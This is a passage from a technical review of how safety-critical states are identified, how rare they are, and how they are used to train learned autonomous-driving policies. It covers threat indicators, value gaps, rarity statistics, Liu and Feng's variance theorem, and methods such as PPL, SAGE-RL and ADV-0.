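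*PRISMA* (2023) describes a way to derive crash probabilities from driving data without assuming how drivers behave. Its worked example uses recorded traffic but covers only one car following another, and the paper leaves sideways conflicts to future work.

A state's criticality also depends on who drives from that point on. The state between the barrier and the lorry has low criticality for a skilled driver, who almost never crashes there, but high criticality for a learner that wobbles. A tester who wants the same labels for every learner has to choose one driver and calculate all the probabilities for that driver.

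### Closing off the escape routes

A car can be in trouble well before a crash is likely, because traffic has left it with few places to go. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, measure this directly. They divide the surrounding road into a grid and use a path planner to find which cells the car could safely reach within a few seconds. They then remove the other road users and repeat the calculation. The *safety threat indicator* is

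(cells reachable on the empty road - cells reachable in traffic) / cells reachable on the empty road

If the car could reach 40 cells on an empty road and only 10 in traffic, the indicator is 0.75. Recalculating it with one vehicle removed at a time shows how much of the threat comes from each vehicle.

In Argoverse, a set of recorded real-world drives, the indicator was zero in at least half of all scenes and reached 0.9 or more in 4.75%. In 1,000 variations of a cut-in in CARLA, the indicator was higher in scenes from runs that ended in a crash, and the chance of a crash within three seconds rose with it. Jha and colleagues also trained a separate safety controller with a reward for keeping the indicator low. The controller reduced the number of runs that ended in an accident from 565 to 128. This is better evidence than a correlation, although all the runs were variations on one manoeuvre.

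The calculation is slow because the planner took over two seconds per cell per vehicle. A scene with ten other vehicles and a hundred cells would take roughly 40 minutes for a single time step. A network trained to imitate the planner took about 6 milliseconds per cell per vehicle. On Argoverse, 83% of the cells the network marked as reachable were reachable, and it found 87% of all reachable cells.

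The indicator measures only the threat from other road users. A concrete barrier or a cliff edge removes cells from both calculations, so a car sliding toward a cliff on an empty road scores zero. A car boxed in by slow traffic probably scores close to 1, even though no collision is imminent. Jha and colleagues also point out that the grid treats every reachable cell as equally safe.

### How much the choice of action matters

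Danger depends on what a wrong action would do. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, turn this into a definition. They call a state critical if

(value of the best action) - (average value of all actions) > t

The value of an action is the policy's estimate of the total discounted reward if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The tester chooses the threshold t.

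Suppose a tester considers five actions. Between the barrier and the lorry, going straight has a value of 10, slight braking 8, slight acceleration 9, and steering slightly left or right -90 each. The average is -30.6, so the gap between the best value and the average is 40.6. On an empty road, the same actions might have values of 10, 8, 10, 9 and 9, with a gap of 0.8. The expert's action is (0, 0) in both states, so the action-magnitude rule labels neither, but the value gap separates them easily.

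The gap depends heavily on which actions are listed. At 72 km/h, almost any large steering command ends in a crash, so a list with many of them produces a wide gap even on an empty road. It would be better to list only actions near the best one. A wide gap can also have causes unrelated to safety, such as a missed turning that loses the policy its reward for arriving. A tester can avoid this by using values based only on collisions. Training methods that handle safety costs separately, like the PPO-Lagrangian method used to train Cai and colleagues' expert, typically estimate similar values.

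The values come from a trained network, so they will show no gap where the policy has never learned that something is dangerous. Huang and colleagues therefore propose showing people the states that a policy treats as critical. A passenger might notice, for instance, that the list includes pedestrians on a crossing but none elsewhere. When they tested the idea on 72 people with the video game Pong, a wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced trust in the policy. A missing critical state made no significant difference to the ratings, so people may not be good at spotting omissions.

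Huang and colleagues also tried labelling a state as critical when the policy was nearly certain which action to take (low *entropy*). This works only if training rewards the policy for acting randomly in states where the choice of action matters little. Otherwise the policy can become almost deterministic, which makes every state look critical. Even with such training, they found the value gap more reliable.

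### Abrupt changes and human takeovers

A tester with no value estimates may still have recordings of the expert driving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, look for moments when the expert does something that its own recent actions don't predict. They train a small network to guess the expert's next action from its previous ones, without any view of the road, and calculate

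action prediction error = (predicted action - actual action)²

The steps with the largest prediction errors are *keyframes*. This is a more careful version of labelling a state by how much the action changes from one step to the next, because the action in a steadily tightening turn changes at every step but is easy to predict. Finding the keyframes takes under 15 minutes on the paper's largest dataset.

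A keyframe isn't necessarily dangerous. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a car waits at a red light with the throttle at zero, and the network predicts zero again. When the light turns green, the expert accelerates and the network's error jumps. They wanted to find such moments to give them more weight in training, so it didn't matter whether the moments were dangerous. In CARLA, a clone that saw several past frames made its largest errors at much the same moments, so keyframes do help locate learners' errors.

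Labelling danger by keyframes has the same weaknesses as labelling it by step-to-step changes. Both miss most of a long manoeuvre and produce false alarms when the expert's control is jittery. Wen and colleagues raise a similar concern about noisy recordings, though they didn't have this problem themselves.

A tester can instead label the states in which a person takes over from the driving policy, relying on that person's judgement. In a demonstration for *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), someone with a gamepad trained a MetaDrive policy in under 12 minutes, and about 1,800 of the 10,000 steps were human demonstration. Counting all of those steps as safety-critical would label 18% of the driving, including much uneventful steering back into position. The dangerous part probably came just before the takeover, so a tester might label the second before it instead.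 People also take over when a car is merely stuck, and they intervene less as the policy improves, which leaves the tester with fewer labels.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, had a human instructor label the states directly. They used the labels to train a *safety network* for highway steering in the racing game Assetto Corsa. Whenever the network classified a state as unsafe during training, a pre-trained safe policy took control until the danger had passed, which reduced accidents, mostly early in training. An instructor can mark a state as unsafe even if no driver reacted to it. However, labelling takes the instructor's time, and a person looking at a screen may well misjudge a closing speed.

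### Trying the other actions

The most direct way to learn what a wrong action would do is to carry it out. Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) did this at 606 decision points in CARLA for *BranchDrive*. They let an expert program drive a route and picked a moment just before it made a safety-relevant manoeuvre. They then reran the route twelve times, each time replacing the expert's action at that moment with a different one for 2.5 seconds before giving control back. The replacements were accelerating straight ahead, braking, steering left and steering right, each at three strengths. With the expert's own drive, this gives thirteen futures for each decision point, each with measurements including how close the car came to other road users and how violently it moved.

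The steering commands were only 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, far below Cai and colleagues' threshold. Even the smallest could cause a crash if applied for 2.5 seconds beside a lorry. A tester could therefore label a state as safety-critical if small changes to the expert's action bring the car much closer to a collision. Khanzada and colleagues do not provide such a label, and they warn against basing one on thresholds for separation or time to collision without validating it separately.

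Their results do show that we shouldn't rely much on one expert's choice. They scored each future on separation, progress and comfort, weighted equally, and the expert's action ranked first of the thirteen in only 13% of the test situations. That doesn't mean the expert is unsafe, since two-thirds of the score measures progress and comfort. But a learner that departs from the expert may well be choosing a better action.

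BranchDrive still relies on the expert to find the decision points, which Khanzada and colleagues chose by looking back over the expert's completed drive for a recognisable response. A hazard that the expert missed, or handled by holding its course, is therefore unlikely to appear. The reruns also aren't exact copies, because other cars could behave slightly differently before the decision point even though the simulator started each route from the beginning with the same settings. Khanzada and colleagues kept 606 of the 2,467 decision points they had found, after removing incomplete sets, incorrectly executed actions and poor matches.

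Predicting the thirteen outcomes would take less computation than simulating them, but the predictions are not yet good enough for safety decisions. Khanzada and colleagues' best trajectory predictor chose actions that scored higher on average than the expert's but brought the car an average of 3.3 centimetres closer to other road users. The margin they added to allow for errors in predicted separation was 7.5 metres, which ruled out every alternative to the expert's action.

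Running the alternatives may be practical for a safety test in a fast simulator, though it is far too slow for a car on the road. At ten steps per simulated second, thirteen futures of 2.5 seconds take 325 steps. A simulator running at 300 steps per second of real time would need about a second per state, or three hours for a drive of 10,000 steps, provided it can return to each state exactly.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | Works without an expert? |
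|---|---|---|---|
| Action magnitude | The expert's action in each state | Hazards that call for a small action or that the expert ignores | No |
| Time to collision | Gap and closing speed | Tailgating, cut-ins, side and rear impacts | Yes |
| Brake and steer threat numbers | Positions, speeds and the car's limits | Sudden moves by other drivers | Yes |
| Criticality | Many crashes or simulated runs, and a chosen driver | Hazards that the chosen driver handles well | Yes |
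| Safety threat indicator | A map, a path planner and other vehicles' future paths | Barriers, cliffs and other fixed hazards | Yes |
| Value gap | Learned values for a list of actions | Dangers that the policy never learned | No, it needs a trained policy |
| Keyframes | Recordings of the expert's actions | Steady manoeuvres and hazards without a reaction | No |
| Human takeovers | A person watching throughout | Hazards that the person overlooks or the learner handles | No, a person is the expert |
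| Trying several actions | A simulator that can repeat a situation | Harm that appears after the trial ends, or from untried actions | Partly, because some driver must take over afterwards |

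## Why safety-critical events are rare in training data

Most recorded driving contains very few safety-critical events, whichever of these methods a tester uses to find them. The number depends on what the tester counts. The frequencies of hard braking, near misses and crashes differ by orders of magnitude but are easily confused.

### Hard brakes, near misses and crashes

Hard braking is by far the most common safety-critical event, occurring 2,000 to 30,000 times per million miles on the roads in California and Virginia that Li, Shahane and colleagues analysed.

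Hard steering is rare on fast roads. *Highway traffic data* (2019) analyses highD, a set of German motorway recordings in which each vehicle is in view for only a short stretch. In these recordings, 0.9% of the vehicles actively braked. The largest sideways acceleration of any vehicle was 1.6 m/s², below the lowest risk level in the analysis.

Naturalistic driving studies are the best source on near misses. The 100-Car study recorded 761 near-crashes, or about 380 per million miles. Neale, Dingus and colleagues, in *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, also count 8,295 "incidents", conflicts that required a milder evasive manoeuvre. Hankey and colleagues found 2,705 near-crashes in the larger SHRP 2 study, and the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives the distance as about 35 million miles. That is about 77 near-crashes per million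 miles, a fifth of the 100-Car rate.

The fivefold gap between the SHRP 2 and 100-Car rates probably reflects more than a difference in how safely people drove. The 100-Car study deliberately recruited many young drivers, and most of the driving was in moderate to heavy traffic around Washington, DC. Reviewers also relied partly on judgement to separate near-crashes from incidents. A near-miss rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the definition and search method used to produce it.

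Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. The 100-Car vehicles hit something 82 times, but this count includes striking kerbs and parking blocks, and police received reports of only 15, according to Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005). *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites a rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles for average American drivers. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly one per hundred million miles (Liu and Feng, 2022, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*).

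| Event | Rate per million miles | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Braking harder than 3 m/s² | 2,000–30,000 | California and Virginia |
| Incident (milder conflict) | 4,100 | 100-Car |
| Near-crash | 77–380 | SHRP 2 and 100-Car |
| Any contact, including kerb strikes | 41–44 | 100-Car and SHRP 2 |
| Police-reported crash | 2–8 | California, Virginia and 100-Car |
| Crash, average US driver | 1.9 | Cited by Feng and colleagues |
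| Death | 0.01 | Cited by Liu and Feng |

A learner trains on time steps rather than miles. The 100-Car study recorded almost 43,000 hours of driving, which is about 1.5 billion steps at ten per second. If each event contains three seconds of real danger, crashes and near-crashes together make up about one step in 62,000. Including incidents raises the share to one in 5,700, and counting only police-reported crashes lowers it to one in 3.4 million. The amount of critical data in this one study therefore varies by a factor of about 600, depending on which events count as critical.

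### What the rest of the data looks like

Much research on learned driving uses nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is simple straight driving. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) similarly reports that in nearly 70% of the training data, the car's heading changes by less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) over the next few seconds.

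*FlowAD* (2026) breaks down 5,119 validation samples by manoeuvre, and few involve anything other than driving straight or stopping. Steady straight driving accounts for 3,704 samples (72%), and another 975 (19%) are labelled as stopping on a straight course. Turns account for 333. The car slows down on a straight course without stopping in only 45 samples (less than 1%), and this category does not require hard braking.

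Waymo measured the scarcity of difficult situations more directly when it assembled a dataset of them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through driving logs that combined hand-written rules with a language model to find events such as aggressive cut-ins, cyclists losing control, and debris or animals on the road. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those results, leaving 0.03% of the original driving. Waymo gives the same figure as the dataset's frequency threshold, stating that its scenarios occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving.

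That threshold is a share of miles, so it can't be compared directly with a crash rate. Each segment in the dataset lasts 20 seconds, which covers a sixth of a mile at 30 miles per hour. In a million miles, 0.03% is 300 miles, or about 1,800 segments. Waymo's "long tail" is therefore several times more common than near-crashes and far more common than crashes.

Other researchers define rarity much more loosely. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks types of driving by their frequency in nuScenes and treats everything outside the most common 80% as long-tail, including overtaking, changing lanes and driving at night. Rare scenarios like these are not necessarily dangerous. For example, changing lanes on an empty road is safe.

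### Why hazards are scarce

Safety-critical events are rare mainly because most traffic is benign. Roads have lanes, lights and margins for error, and other drivers usually want to avoid a crash too. Feng and colleagues simulated highway driving and classified states as critical using a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as a second. Even when they were training other cars to provoke crashes, 99.7% to 99.8% of steps were uncritical. The critical states were brief, but most long drives contained some. On a three-lane road, only 9% of 25-kilometre drives had none, compared with 96% of 400-metre drives on a two-lane road.

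Good experts make safety-critical events even rarer. A driver who sees a queue early and slows gently leaves no near miss in the recording. In the 100-Car study, inattention contributed to 78% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes, and an expert who never looked away would have avoided many of these. About 7% of the drivers had three or four crashes each, which must be at least a quarter of all the crashes in the study. A researcher who screens out bad drivers to get clean demonstrations loses most of those events. The learner then has little to copy when its own mistakes lead it into a dangerous state, which is the covariate shift described earlier.

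Hazards also come in many kinds, each much rarer than hazards overall. Neale and colleagues sorted their conflicts into 18 categories. Half of the 761 near-crashes involved a vehicle ahead, but only six involved a pedestrian and none involved a cyclist. Each kind is rarer still in specific driving conditions. If a quarter of pedestrian near-crashes happened at night and, independently, a tenth happened in rain, we would expect one on a rainy night about every 13 million miles.

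In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use the term *curse of rarity* for the problem that dangerous events have a very low probability and are spread over a huge number of combinations of weather, road layout and behaviour. Because the events vary so much, a thousand recordings of one hazard may teach a network very little about another. Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the distribution isn't essential to the problem, though people often describe it as a "long tail".

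The last cause is that failures become rarer as the learner improves. A learner that collects data by driving and fails once every 1,000 miles will gather 100 failures in 100,000 miles. When it has improved to one failure every million miles, the next 100 will take 100 million miles. Each improvement therefore increases the driving needed to collect data for the next one, and Liu and Feng regard this as a large part of why safety is so hard to improve.

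Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, so learning to drive safely doesn't necessarily require millions of miles. At the average speed and near-crash rate of the 100-Car study, a hundred hours would include about two near-crashes. But people already have years of experience with moving objects and other people's intentions, so they don't have to learn everything from driving data. The problem discussed below is specific to networks that must learn everything from that data.

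### What rarity does to training

Researchers usually train a network on one *batch* of samples at a time. For each sample, they compute a *gradient*, which gives how strongly and in which direction to adjust each weight to improve the network's output on that sample. They average the gradients over the batch, adjust the weights, and take the next batch.

Suppose one sample in 10,000 is critical, which is between the two estimates for the 100-Car data with and without incidents. A batch of 1,024 randomly drawn samples contains no critical one with probability

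(1 - 1/10,000)^1,024 ≈ 0.90

Nine in ten training updates use no information about critical states. The rest usually include a single critical sample, which contributes 1/1,024 of the batch average. If the rate is as low as one critical sample in 62,000, about 98% of batches have none.

Larger batches do not change the proportions. In a full pass through the data, the network still trains on each critical sample once, and on 9,999 other samples for every critical one.

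The loss that researchers watch during training is also an average, so it can fall while the errors in critical states grow. Suppose the squared error is 0.010 in each of 9,999 normal states and 1.0 in the one critical state, for an average of 0.0101. If more training lowers each normal error to 0.009 but doubles the critical error to 2.0, the average still falls by about 9%, to 0.0092, which looks like steady progress on a graph.

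On the nuScenes dataset, Li, Yu and colleagues tested a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. Over the next three seconds, its path was an average of 0.83 metres from the human driver's. UniAD, an elaborate driving network, was off by 1.03 metres without the car's own speed and motion as inputs. But the rule's path crossed the edge of the road 8.6% of the time, against 1.9% for UniAD. Adding the car's speed and motion to UniAD's inputs cut its average error to 0.46 metres, so the network did learn something useful. With those inputs, though, average error is a weak test of whether a network uses its cameras. When the team blanked out every camera image for another network, VAD, its planning scores barely changed.

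Average error can be a poor measure of driving quality even when hard cases aren't rare. Waymo's dataset contains only unusual scenarios, so easy driving can't dominate the average. Xu and colleagues found that average distance from the recorded path was only mildly related to a score based on paths that people had rated for safety, legality and other qualities. One of the 19 entries they compared had among the lowest average errors but a much worse score than most. Distance from one recorded path penalises safe alternatives, as the deviation ratio does.

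### Liu and Feng's theorem

In Liu and Feng's formulation, X is a training sample and Y is its gradient. The gradient has one component for each weight, and the argument applies to each component separately. They divide all possible samples into normal events A and critical events B, so that each sample belongs to exactly one group. The researcher wants the average of Y over the whole distribution and estimates it from n random samples.

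The usual estimate averages every gradient. The alternative sets the gradients of normal samples to zero:

- ordinary estimate = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ
- filtered estimate = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ × I(Xᵢ)

Here I(Xᵢ) is 1 if sample i is critical and 0 if it is normal. Both sums are divided by n, the total number of samples, so the filtered estimate doesn't depend on finding more critical data.

The theorem requires that normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average:

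E[Y × (1 - I(X))] = 0

Individual normal samples can still have large gradients, as long as they cancel out. The estimates with and without the filter are then both correct on average, because the removed samples contribute zero to the expected gradient. Filtering also can't increase the variance. For a single sample, the variance is E[Y²] - μ² without the filter and E[Y² × I(X)] - μ² with it, where μ is the true gradient. The difference is the contribution of normal samples to E[Y²], which can't be negative.

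To find out how much noise, Liu and Feng add an assumption that squared gradients are, on average, as large in critical samples as in the rest. Then

variance of ordinary estimate / variance of filtered estimate ≥ 10^r, where r = -log₁₀(share of critical events)

If one sample in 10,000 is critical, the *rarity* r is 4 and the ratio is at least 10,000. At one in a million, r is 6 and the ratio is at least a million.

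Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth, but it is exponential in r only because r is a logarithm. The ratio is inversely proportional to the frequency itself, so events that are ten times rarer make the ratio ten times larger. In their 2022 version, they write the ratio as 1 divided by the critical share.

Suppose each normal sample has a gradient of +1 or -1 with equal probability, each critical sample has a gradient of +1, and one sample in 10,000 is critical. In a batch of 10,000, the critical samples add about 1 to the total gradient, while the normal ones add a random amount, typically around 100 in either direction. The ordinary estimate therefore has the wrong sign almost half the time. If the normal gradients are set to zero, the total is about 1, give or take 1.

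Measuring this gradient to within 10% takes about 10 billion samples with the ordinary estimate and about a million with the filtered one. Filtering removes the noise of normal driving, but it doesn't make critical events more common, so it still takes about a million random samples to collect 100 critical ones.

The example also shows a weakness in how Liu and Feng interpret their result. They write that the ordinary estimate's variance will grow exponentially with rarity as long as the filtered estimate's variance doesn't shrink exponentially, and they expect rarity to have little effect on the filtered variance. But in the example, the ordinary variance hardly changes as critical events become rarer, and the filtered variance shrinks in proportion to their frequency. Under Liu and Feng's own assumption about squared gradients, this must happen unless typical gradients get larger as events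 get rarer. Rarity makes the true gradient tiny while the noise stays the same, so the problem is better described as a low signal-to-noise ratio, which is how Liu and Feng also described it in 2022.

### When normal data still matter

The condition that normal events contribute zero expected gradient fits some tasks much better than others. Liu and Feng's main example is a network trained to make a self-driving car crash by controlling the traffic around it. In one such experiment, Feng and colleagues rewarded the network only for crashes, so long stretches of ordinary driving contained almost no information about which manoeuvre would cause a crash. A network trained on every step never improved. This result supports the theorem for tasks where the condition roughly holds.

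Imitating an expert is different because a new learner can't yet keep to its lane, so almost every ordinary state pushes its weights in a consistent direction. If the car pulls to the right, for example, thousands of straight-road samples all have gradients that correct the pull. Discarding these samples removes the training signal the learner needs most, since a car that can't steer along an empty road will soon be in a dangerous state. The gradient estimated from the remaining samples is also no longer correct on average.

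The condition becomes more plausible once the learner drives well in ordinary traffic, but it can fail even then. Suppose training has continued until the average loss stops falling. The total gradient is then zero, so if the critical samples still contribute a nonzero gradient, the normal samples must contribute an equal and opposite one. This can happen when the network can't distinguish the two kinds of state, or is too small to respond to them differently. Dropping the normal data would then improve the network's driving in critical states but worsen it in ordinary traffic.

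Liu and Feng argue that the condition needn't hold exactly, and that the normal contribution only has to be close to zero and much smaller than the critical one. A learner whose gradients cancel does not meet this weaker condition either.

For an imitator, the theorem's assumption about squared gradients tends to fail late in training, whereas its other assumption tends to fail early. The squared-gradient assumption is most plausible at the start, when the weights are random and the size of a gradient has little to do with danger. Later, the learner's errors become small in normal states but may remain large in critical ones. If squared gradients in critical samples are 100 times the overall average and one sample in 10,000 is critical, the variance ratio is about 100 instead of 10,000. The theorem explains well why rare events are hard to learn from, but 10^r is not a reliable estimate of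 how much a particular driving policy would gain from filtering.

### Finding the critical states

Using the filtered estimate requires knowing which samples are critical, and Liu and Feng treat this as an unsolved problem. The right way to separate critical samples from the rest depends on the task and the network's objective, and there is no general theory for doing it. A researcher could train a classifier to recognise critical states, but its training data would also contain too few of them.

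A simulator can detect crashes automatically, but Liu and Feng explain in their 2022 version that crashes alone are not enough to lower a car's crash rate, because the gradient has to reflect both what led to crashes and what prevented them. Suppose the learner brakes at -0.4 behind a stopped lorry and hits it, and on another drive brakes at -0.8 and stops in time. A dataset of crashes contains only the first drive, which shows that -0.4 was a poor choice. The evidence that braking harder would have worked comes from the near miss on the second drive.

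Part of a crash recording may also be irrelevant. If a car drives normally for 30 seconds before another driver swerves into its path, most of what the car did in those 30 seconds had nothing to do with the crash. So a critical set built from whole crash recordings includes plenty of normal driving and omits the cases where the car escaped a crash.

The theorem implies that putting a normal state in the critical set adds some noise, whereas leaving out a critical state removes part of the true gradient from the filtered estimate, and collecting more data in the same way won't restore it. It is therefore better to include too many states than too few. Feng and colleagues' measure tends to include too many because it overestimates the chance of a crash.

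Another approach, which Liu and Feng mention, is Tesla's *shadow mode*. It picks out events by comparing what a human driver does with what the automated system would have done. This resembles counting deviation states but doesn't require the human's action to be large. Liu and Feng add that the literature gives no details of how it works, so it is hard to judge how well it separates danger from differences in driving style.

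### A denser but less specific set

Cai and colleagues' label makes this division with little effort, treating the labelled states as the critical events. Its main advantage for training is that labelled states are frequent. If the rule labels one state in 100, a batch of 1,024 has about ten labelled states on average, and only about one batch in 30,000 has none. A few hours of driving also give a tester enough labelled states to compute a ratio, whereas waiting for the same number of crashes would take years.

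Most of the states the rule labels may be harmless. If one state in 10,000 is critical and the rule labels one in 100, at most 1% of the labelled states are critical, even if the rule misses none. By the theorem's formula, filtering on this set would reduce the variance by a factor of 100, whereas labelling only the critical states would reduce it by a factor of 10,000. With an expert as jittery as Shamass's original policy, which might trigger the label in about half of all states, the factor would be only about 2.

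City driving would probably fill the set with routine turns. In *FlowAD*'s breakdown of nuScenes, turns outnumber samples of slowing while driving straight by more than seven to one. On a motorway like those in highD, the set would consist almost entirely of braking and, depending on the expert, hard acceleration.

The rule also makes the more serious of the two errors. It leaves out hazards that call for a small action, and collecting more data will not add them to the set. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 would recover some of them, but would also add a great deal of ordinary driving.

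## Methods that train on more of the rare states

A researcher who can find dangerous states, even roughly, can train the learner on more of them. The extra examples can come from existing recordings, from an expert who takes over at chosen moments, or from a simulator that creates hazards. All three sources can make the learner's ordinary driving worse.

### Giving recorded hazards more weight

The easiest method uses driving data that has already been collected. The researcher picks out the frames with hard braking or sharp turning, then either trains the network on them more often or multiplies their loss by a weight. On average, the two have the same effect on the gradient.

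Wen and colleagues instead gave extra weight to keyframes, where the expert's recent actions don't predict its next one well. A clone that sees several past frames can get a low average error by repeating the expert's last action, because most driving changes little from one step to the next. Repeating the last action fails at keyframes, so the extra weight raises the training loss of a clone that does this.

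Either kind of weighting can teach a learner to brake for no reason. Suppose a hundred states look identical to the network, and the expert braked at -0.8 in one of them, where the car ahead was slowing, and did nothing in the other 99. This can happen in MetaDrive because a single laser sweep doesn't measure closing speeds. A network that minimises squared error outputs the average, -0.008. If the braking frame has a weight of 50, the output becomes

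(50 × -0.8) / (50 + 99) ≈ -0.27

and the learner applies about a quarter of its braking force in all hundred states.

Weighting by Cai and colleagues' label would do the same to the throttle. If the expert's throttle is 0.8 in 30 of the hundred states and 0.2 in the other 70, the average is 0.38, but a weight of 10 on the 30 labelled states raises the output to 0.69.

The bias arises because the weight depends on what the expert did. A weight that depends only on what the network observes, such as the gap to the car ahead, is the same for all hundred states and leaves their average unchanged. This is a good reason to choose frames by the car's surroundings instead of by the size of the expert's action.

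Importance weights also remove the bias. The researcher still draws critical frames more often, but multiplies each frame's loss by

(its share of the recorded data) / (its share of the training batches)

The average gradient is then the same as without oversampling. This removes the needless braking but also the extra emphasis on hazards, so the only possible gain is a less noisy gradient.

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is critical and the researcher raises that share to one in ten. A batch of 1,024 then contains about 100 critical frames, each with a weight of 0.001. If gradients in normal frames average out to zero and are a thousandth as large as those in critical frames, the variance of the gradient estimate falls by a factor of more than 80. If gradients are equally large in both kinds of frame, the variance rises by 11%, because nearly all the noise comes from normal frames and the batch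 now has fewer of them. So corrected oversampling helps mainly once the learner drives well in ordinary traffic.

Some bias may be worth keeping, because squared error penalizes a needless brake and a missed brake of the same size equally, though only the missed one is likely to cause a crash. But the weight should then reflect how much worse the crash is, which is unrelated to how rare the frame is.

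Weighting also can't add information. The 100-Car study recorded six near-crashes with pedestrians, and a weight of 1,000 would make a network fit those six very closely, including details that had nothing to do with the danger.

In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues measured how much a driving policy improves when it is trained further on recorded hazards. They trained a camera-based policy on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a set of recorded real-world drives, and then found 5,340 scenes in which its planned path hit something or left the road. That is about a tenth of the training scenes, so "hard" describes these cases better than "rare". Further imitation training on them raised the policy's success rate on 288 hard test scenes from 73.7% to 74.5%, a difference of about two scenes.

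### Correcting the learner before it fails

Interactive methods such as AIM collect new data where the learner makes mistakes. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, by the same three researchers, presents a method meant to learn more from each correction. Once a second, a program predicts the car's path if the learner holds its current action for the next ten steps, and draws it on the expert's screen. If the path leads to a crash, the expert takes over for those ten steps.

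An early takeover prevents the crash, but it also means that the car never reaches the dangerous states, so the expert's driving contains no examples of them. The method, PPL, fills the gap by assuming that the expert's correction would also have been right in the first four predicted states. For each of these it stores the expert's action a⁺ and the learner's rejected action a⁻, both taken from the moment of the takeover, and trains on the loss

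-log σ(β log π(a⁺|s) - β log π(a⁻|s))

Here π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking action a in state s, the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as a⁺ becomes more likely relative to a⁻. PPL adds an ordinary imitation loss on the expert's actual driving.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL) reports a 76% success rate in MetaDrive after 10,000 steps, of which human experts drove 2,900. PVP reached 46% and Thrifty-DAgger 45% in the same number of steps. With a trained policy as the expert, PPL succeeded in 81% of drives, but in only 42% without the loss on predicted states.

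Copying the expert's correction in the predicted states, without using the learner's rejected action, gave 36%. The reused correction therefore works poorly by itself, and seems to help mainly when contrasted with the action the learner was about to take.

The main risk is that the expert's correction is wrong for later states. If the expert swerves left at the takeover, the right action half a second later may be to straighten up. Success peaked when PPL used four predicted states, or 0.4 seconds, and declined with longer horizons.

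The forecast can also be wrong. A faster version of PPL assumes other vehicles stand still, so it can't predict a cut-in and may predict a crash with a car that will have moved away by then. This version still succeeded in 78% of drives.

### Calling the expert when the predicted risk is high

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, automate the decision to take over. Their method, SAGE-RL, trains several networks to predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation, and combines their outputs into a number called *fear*:

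fear = β × (predicted chance of a violation) + (1 - β) × (uncertainty of the prediction)

Here β is a constant between 0 and 1. The expert takes over when fear exceeds a threshold, which drops when the networks have been predicting the next state badly. Hu and colleagues call this prediction error *curiosity*. If the threshold ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, a fear of 0.6 could trigger a takeover on an unfamiliar road but not on a familiar one.

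The learner trains by reinforcement learning with a penalty for fear, and it also imitates the expert's actions from the takeovers, each with the weight

exp(Q(s, expert's action) - Q(s, learner's action))

where Q is the estimated long-term value of an action. If the expert's action is worth 2 more than the learner's, its weight is 7.4, and if it is worth 2 less, 0.14. Unlike weighting by action magnitude, this can give a large weight to a tiny steering correction beside a lorry, provided that the estimated values are right.

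Hu and colleagues tested SAGE-RL on short traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, in which a program had altered the other cars' paths to provoke crashes. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Shamass used. On the 400 training scenes, the collision rate was 9.1% with SAGE-RL and 39.2% with SAC. On the 100 test scenes, the rates were 13.2% and 43.8%.

SAC is a weak baseline, though, because it has neither an expert nor a danger signal. FNI-RL, an earlier method that also predicts danger, had a collision rate of 29.0% on the test scenes, and SAGE-RL's was 54% lower. FNI-RL doesn't learn from an expert either, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of timing the expert's help well from the benefit of having an expert at all.

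A test with a small indoor robot is more informative about timing. SAGE-RL reached the goal in all 80 trials, while HG-DAgger, which also learns from an expert, reached it in 70. But the two methods differ in more than timing, and the robot moved at less than half a metre per second.

Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be unreliable when sensors are damaged or a scene is highly unusual. SAGE-RL could therefore call the expert too late in some of the rare situations where help matters most.

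### Attacking the learner in simulation

The methods described so far depend on hazards supplied from outside the training program. In *adversarial training*, the program controls another car to try to create hazards while the learner practises handling them. The difficulty is creating hazards that could also occur in real traffic.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduced a version called ADV-0 and tested it in MetaDrive on scenes recorded by Waymo. A traffic model first proposes several paths for the other car. For each path, the program estimates the reward J that the learner would earn, by laying the path over the learner's recent drives through the same scene. It then picks a path with a probability proportional to

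exp(-J/τ)

where τ controls how strongly it favours damaging paths. Suppose three paths would leave the learner with rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. With τ at 0.1, the program picks the first about 98% of the time, and with τ at 5 it picks almost at random.

ADV-0 also updates the traffic model. It compares pairs of proposed paths and raises the probability of the one that lowers the learner's reward more, with a penalty for straying from ordinary traffic. ADV-0 alternates between this update and training the learner against the new attacks. The learner's failures change as it improves, so a fixed set of attacks would gradually stop exposing them. Because the attacks target reward, they also expose failures other than crashes, such as stalling at a junction.

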